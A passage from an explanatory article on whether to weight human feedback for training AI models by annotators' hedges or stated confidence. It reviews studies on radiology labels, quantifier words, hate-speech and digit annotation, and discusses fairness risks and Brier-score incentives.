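(mean of *w*)² ÷ (mean of *w*²) = 0.55² ÷ 0.425 ≈ 71%.

The weights do as much damage as throwing away 29% of the feedback at random.

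### Hedged findings in radiology reports

One of the few tests of training on people's hedges comes from medicine. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained models to recognise conditions in chest X-rays. They used a rule-based program to extract labels from radiologists' reports on 224,316 X-rays. The program marked effusions as present if a report described "moderate bilateral effusions", and marked edema as uncertain if a report mentioned something that "may represent" edema.

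Uncertain labels were too common to ignore. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of a lung, 12.8% of the studies had an uncertain label and only 6.8% had a positive one. The researchers tried five ways of using these labels and compared the resulting models with the majority view of three radiologists on X-rays from 200 other patients. The table shows the chance that a model would score a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it.

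| Treatment of uncertain labels | Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 81.8% | 82.8% | 93.8% |
| Count them as absent | 81.1% | 84.0% | 93.2% |
| Count them as present | 85.8% | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Replace them with an earlier model's predictions | 83.3% | 83.1% | 93.9% |
| Make "uncertain" a third category | 82.1% | 85.4% | 93.7% |

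Treating a hedged finding as an unhedged one worked best for atelectasis but worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" are naming the most likely finding, not expressing much doubt. Radiologists also often write "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The program marked both conditions as uncertain in such cases, but the panel that looked at the X-rays often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation wasn't.

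Many of the uncertain labels for cardiomegaly came from wording that didn't express doubt. Some reports described borderline cases, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", where the radiologist may have been sure that the heart was slightly large. Others said "heart size is stable", which means only that the heart hasn't changed. Ignoring the uncertain labels gave the worst result, probably because it removed borderline cases the model needed to learn from. The same could happen with feedback on AI answers. If annotators hedge most about difficult comparisons, a developer who gives hedged judgments little weight will train the model mainly on easy ones.

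The differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers tested only whether the best treatment beat the worst, which makes a significant result easier to find. They found one for atelectasis and cardiomegaly but not for consolidation. They also used the same 200 patients to select the best versions of each model and to compare the treatments. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still describes the same treatments for the dataset's uncertain labels.

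None of the five treatments uses the strength of a hedge, since every uncertain finding gets the same label. A developer could improve on them by having experts check a sample for each combination of hedge and topic. If the experts confirmed 80% of the findings described as "possible atelectasis" and 20% of those described as "possible consolidation", the soft labels would be 0.8 and 0.2.

### Learning from "usually"

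Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018), in *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, gave different words different numbers. They wanted people to teach a program with sentences such as "emails that I reply to are usually important", without labelling any emails. Their system turned this sentence into the statement that 70% of the emails a person replies to are important. They chose the numbers by intuition. "Always" and "definitely" were 0.95, "usually" and "likely" 0.70, "often" 0.50, "sometimes" 0.30, "rarely" 0.10 and "never" 0.05.

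The system then trained a classifier on unlabelled examples. It repeatedly estimated labels that fitted both the classifier's current predictions and the sentences, then updated the classifier to match those estimates. The sentences influenced the labels but were not strict rules, so the system could tolerate some wrong or contradictory ones.

In the main test, online workers looked at coloured shapes from two categories and wrote sentences to help someone else tell the categories apart. The test had 50 such tasks, with an average of 4.3 sentences each.

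| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 52.4% |
| Same number for every word | 54.5% |
| Every number rounded to 0 or 1 | 67.9% |
| A different number for each word or group of words | 75.1% |
| People who read the same sentences | 73.4% |
| Best possible classifier | 83.1% |

The numbers account for a gain of about 7 points over rounded numbers, which keep the direction of the advice but lose its strength. The gain is more than 20 points over using the same number for every word, but that makes "never" equal to "always", so it removes the direction as well as the strength. The comparison with rounded numbers is fairer for feedback, because the annotator's choice of A or B already gives the direction.

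That is still encouraging, especially as the numbers were crude. When Srivastava and colleagues checked them against the shapes, "likely" stood for a much higher frequency than 0.70, and "sometimes" covered too wide a range for a single number to make much sense. Small changes to the numbers had little effect on accuracy. *LaSQuE* (2022) later learned the meanings of such words instead of fixing them in advance. It improved accuracy on new tasks by up to 7 points over earlier methods, though it also changed the order in which the model learned its tasks.

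However, most of these words describe how often something happens rather than how sure the writer is. The workers could also see the frequencies they were describing, as people could in the marble experiment. The system ignored sentences without one of its listed words. In an older collection of sentences about emails, only about a third contained such a word. Someone weighting rationales can't leave out the unhedged ones, which may be the majority.

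### Explanations that change a rating

An explanation can also improve a rating without revealing anything about the rater's confidence. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues had workers judge whether answers to questions about news articles were complete, or were missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explain each judgment. GPT-4 then read the rating and the explanation and scored the answer from 0 to 100, following a rubric that set how many points to deduct for each kind of omission.

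Three experts scored 145 of the judgments using the same rubric. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' mean score by 8.1 points on average. A fixed conversion of the four ratings to 100, 70, 30 and 0 was off by 10.1 points.

Most of this improvement didn't depend on reading individual explanations. When the researchers used GPT-4's average score for each of the four ratings as a new fixed conversion, the error was 8.4 points, almost as low. The gain came from answers missing minor information, for which 70 was a poor value. For answers missing major information, the original 30 was slightly closer to the experts' scores than GPT-4's average was. Without the rubric, GPT-4's error rose to 12.9 points, worse than ignoring the explanations. Agreement between workers stayed about the same after rescaling.

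Wadhwa and colleagues' score measures the answer's completeness, not the worker's confidence, and they did not look for hedges. But their comparison is a good model for testing a program that does. Before concluding that the program understands each rationale, its developer should check whether a few fixed weights would work as well as the program.

### Training with stated confidence

If annotators rate their own confidence, the developer doesn't have to interpret hedges. Even then, it isn't obvious that low-confidence judgments should count for less. OpenAI found that such labels still improved its reward models for summaries, and more recent results are mixed.

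Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, used ratings from 43 people who had read 90 German sentences about women. Each person rated how hateful a sentence was and then how confident they were, from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted the ratings by whether the person was confident or unsure by their own standards, and whether the rating was close to other people's.

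| | Close to others' ratings | Far from others' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,137 | 881 |
| Unsure | 775 | 570 |

Confident judgments were far from other people's 44% of the time, compared with 42% for unsure ones, so confidence barely predicted whether someone held a minority view.

The researchers then left out people with too few judgments in some of these groups, trained a separate model for each of the others, and reduced the weight of one group of judgments at a time from 1 to 0.3. They did this with a general German language model and with one that had already learned to detect hate speech. These are the average F1 scores:

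| Judgments with reduced weight | General model | Hate-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 67.9 |
| Confident, far from others | 54.4 | 67.5 |
| Unsure, far from others | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Unsure, close to others | 59.2 | 64.9 |

Reducing the weight of unsure judgments helped in one case out of four. A different formula, which cut the weight most for the most extreme judgments, helped the general model in both cases and hurt the hate-speech model in both. Some of this is probably noise, since each person's model had only about nine test sentences and reducing the weight of randomly chosen judgments sometimes improved the scores too. Alaçam and colleagues intended the weights for studying the models, not improving them, and the results don't support a general rule that unsure judgments should get less weight.

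Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, got clearer results from a simpler task. They showed 480 people images of digits, some handwritten and some blended from two digits. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers turned the answers into soft labels in two ways, counting "unsure" either as much as "yes" or half as much. If someone answered "yes" for 1 and "unsure" for 7, each digit would get 50% under equal weighting, while 1 would get 67% and 7 would get 33% under half weighting. Each image's label was the average over about six annotators.

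This is how accurately the strongest of three small models identified images on which annotators disagreed:

| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Blended digits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice only | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| Soft labels, "unsure" worth half | 76.6% | 65.1% |
| Soft labels, "unsure" worth the same as "yes" | 77.2% | 65.5% |

Soft labels helped, especially with calibration. A standard measure of the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the annotators' answers fell by about 60% for handwritten digits and by almost half for blended ones. But the value assigned to "unsure" hardly mattered.

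The method partly explains why. Each annotator's answers form a probability distribution that has to add up to 100%. Someone who answers "unsure" for 7 and "no" for everything else therefore gives 7 the full 100%, whatever value "unsure" has. That value matters only when a person answers "yes" for one digit and "unsure" for another, so this experiment didn't test whether hesitant people should have less influence. Pavlovic and colleagues also acknowledge that they ignored differences in how readily people answer "unsure".

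### Human preferences

No published work appears to have trained a reward model on human preferences weighted by the hedges in annotators' reasons. Researchers have used other signals, and the choice of weights can matter a lot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed annotators whose ratings were highly inconsistent. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, though it doesn't prove that the new verdicts were better.

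*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates annotators' reliability while training a reward model shared by all of them. Reliability here means how well a person's choices fit that model. People who were more fluent in English came out as slightly more reliable, which could be a reason to give second-language writers a little less weight. But a less fluent annotator with unusual preferences would look unreliable even if they knew exactly what they wanted.

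Researchers have also counted hedges in the answers that annotators compare, rather than in the annotators' feedback. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones of similar length, though GPT-4V, not a person, judged them. If people have the same preference, a program that scores rationales could wrongly attribute an answer's hedges to the annotator. For example, an annotator might write "I chose A because it says the fee may have changed", and the program would count the "may" even though it belongs to the answer.

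### How weighting can go wrong

Writers who hedge out of politeness, or because of how they learned English, lose influence under any fixed table of weights. Dividing each weight by the average weight of that writer's judgments is a partial remedy. Each writer's weights then average 1, so hedges only shift influence among that writer's own judgments. Like subtracting each writer's average number of hedges, this also hides real differences in knowledge between writers, so it suits questions of taste better than questions of fact.

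Weighting can also silence people who are right to raise a minority view but do so tentatively. Suppose ten annotators judge whether a joke is offensive. Seven say firmly that it's fine, and three write that it might offend people like them. If all ten count equally, 30% object. If the firm judgments have a weight of 0.9 and the hedged ones 0.6, the share drops to 1.8 ÷ 8.1, or 22%. A company that reviews any joke to which at least a quarter of people object would no longer review this one. The three may have hedged because they expected to be outnumbered, in which case the weights reduce their influence because they are in the minority.

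In the hate-speech data, discarding every unsure judgment would have removed 39% of the judgments that were far from other people's ratings. Some of the removed judgments were probably guesses, but others may have been real opinions that the person hadn't fully worked out.

Annotators may also stop hedging once hedges count. Anyone who learns that "I think" reduces their influence has a reason to write "clearly" instead, and the reason is stronger if the weights affect their pay. The words would then show who had heard about the rule. A confidence rating has the same weakness, but there is a known way to reward honesty. The developer can mix in items with known answers and pay a bonus of up to £1 on each, according to the formula

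£1 × (1 − (*c* − *o*)²),

where *c* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 if the annotator was right and 0 if not. This is the Brier score turned into money. For an annotator who is really 60% sure, the average bonuses would be:

| Annotator states | Bonus of 1p per point of confidence | Bonus based on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60p | 76p |
| 95% | 95p | 64p |

Under the Brier bonus, annotators earn the most on average by reporting their true confidence. *Judging with Confidence* uses the same kind of reward to train language models that judge answers. The bonus is hard to apply to hedges because the developer would first have to convert them into numbers. Annotators who knew the conversion table would in effect be giving numerical ratings, and those who didn't know it couldn't tell which words would earn the most.

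### Ask, calibrate or supplement

For new data, it is usually best to ask annotators for a confidence rating. If each rating took three seconds, adding one to all of HelpSteer3's 120,000 justifications would have taken annotators about 100 hours, far less than writing the justifications did. The question should be about confidence in the choice, separate from how much better one answer is, and should let annotators say that they can't judge.

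Researchers disagree about what scale people should use to report their confidence. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numbers because people are poor at estimating probabilities, while Alaçam and colleagues prefer fine scales because these capture small differences in judgment. A fine scale seems better if the developer has some items with known answers. The developer can use those items to correct for someone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time, but can't recover distinctions that a coarse scale didn't record.

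A developer could also collect confidence ratings on a small sample from each person, learn how that person hedges, and then rely on their words. With about 50 rated judgments per person, this could work for a small team that stays together for months. It would have been impossible for HelpSteer3, whose 6,400 annotators wrote an average of only 19 justifications each. Checking accuracy takes even longer, because a developer needs about 64 checked uses of "maybe" to learn that one person is right 80% of the time, give or take 10 points, when they use that word. If people are already rating 50 judgments, it is usually easier to have them rate the rest. Calibration is therefore most useful for old feedback from people who are still available.

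If the writers are gone and left no ratings, equal weights are the safest starting point. The developer could ask experts to recheck 200 hedged and 200 plain judgments, with equal numbers of the two from each writer so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. If about 80% of the judgments are right overall, an accuracy gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups would have about an 80% chance of being statistically significant. If no gap appears, the developer has little reason to weight by hedges.

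Hedges can still be useful when ratings are available. The developer can test whether adding them to the ratings improves predictions of which judgments experts will confirm, and leave them out if it doesn't. Hedges can also help the developer decide what to check. This is less risky than using them as weights, because a misread hedge then wastes a few minutes instead of distorting the result. If an annotator gives a confidence rating of 5 out of 5 but writes "I think A is right, though I don't know the visa rules", someone who knows those rules should check the comparison.
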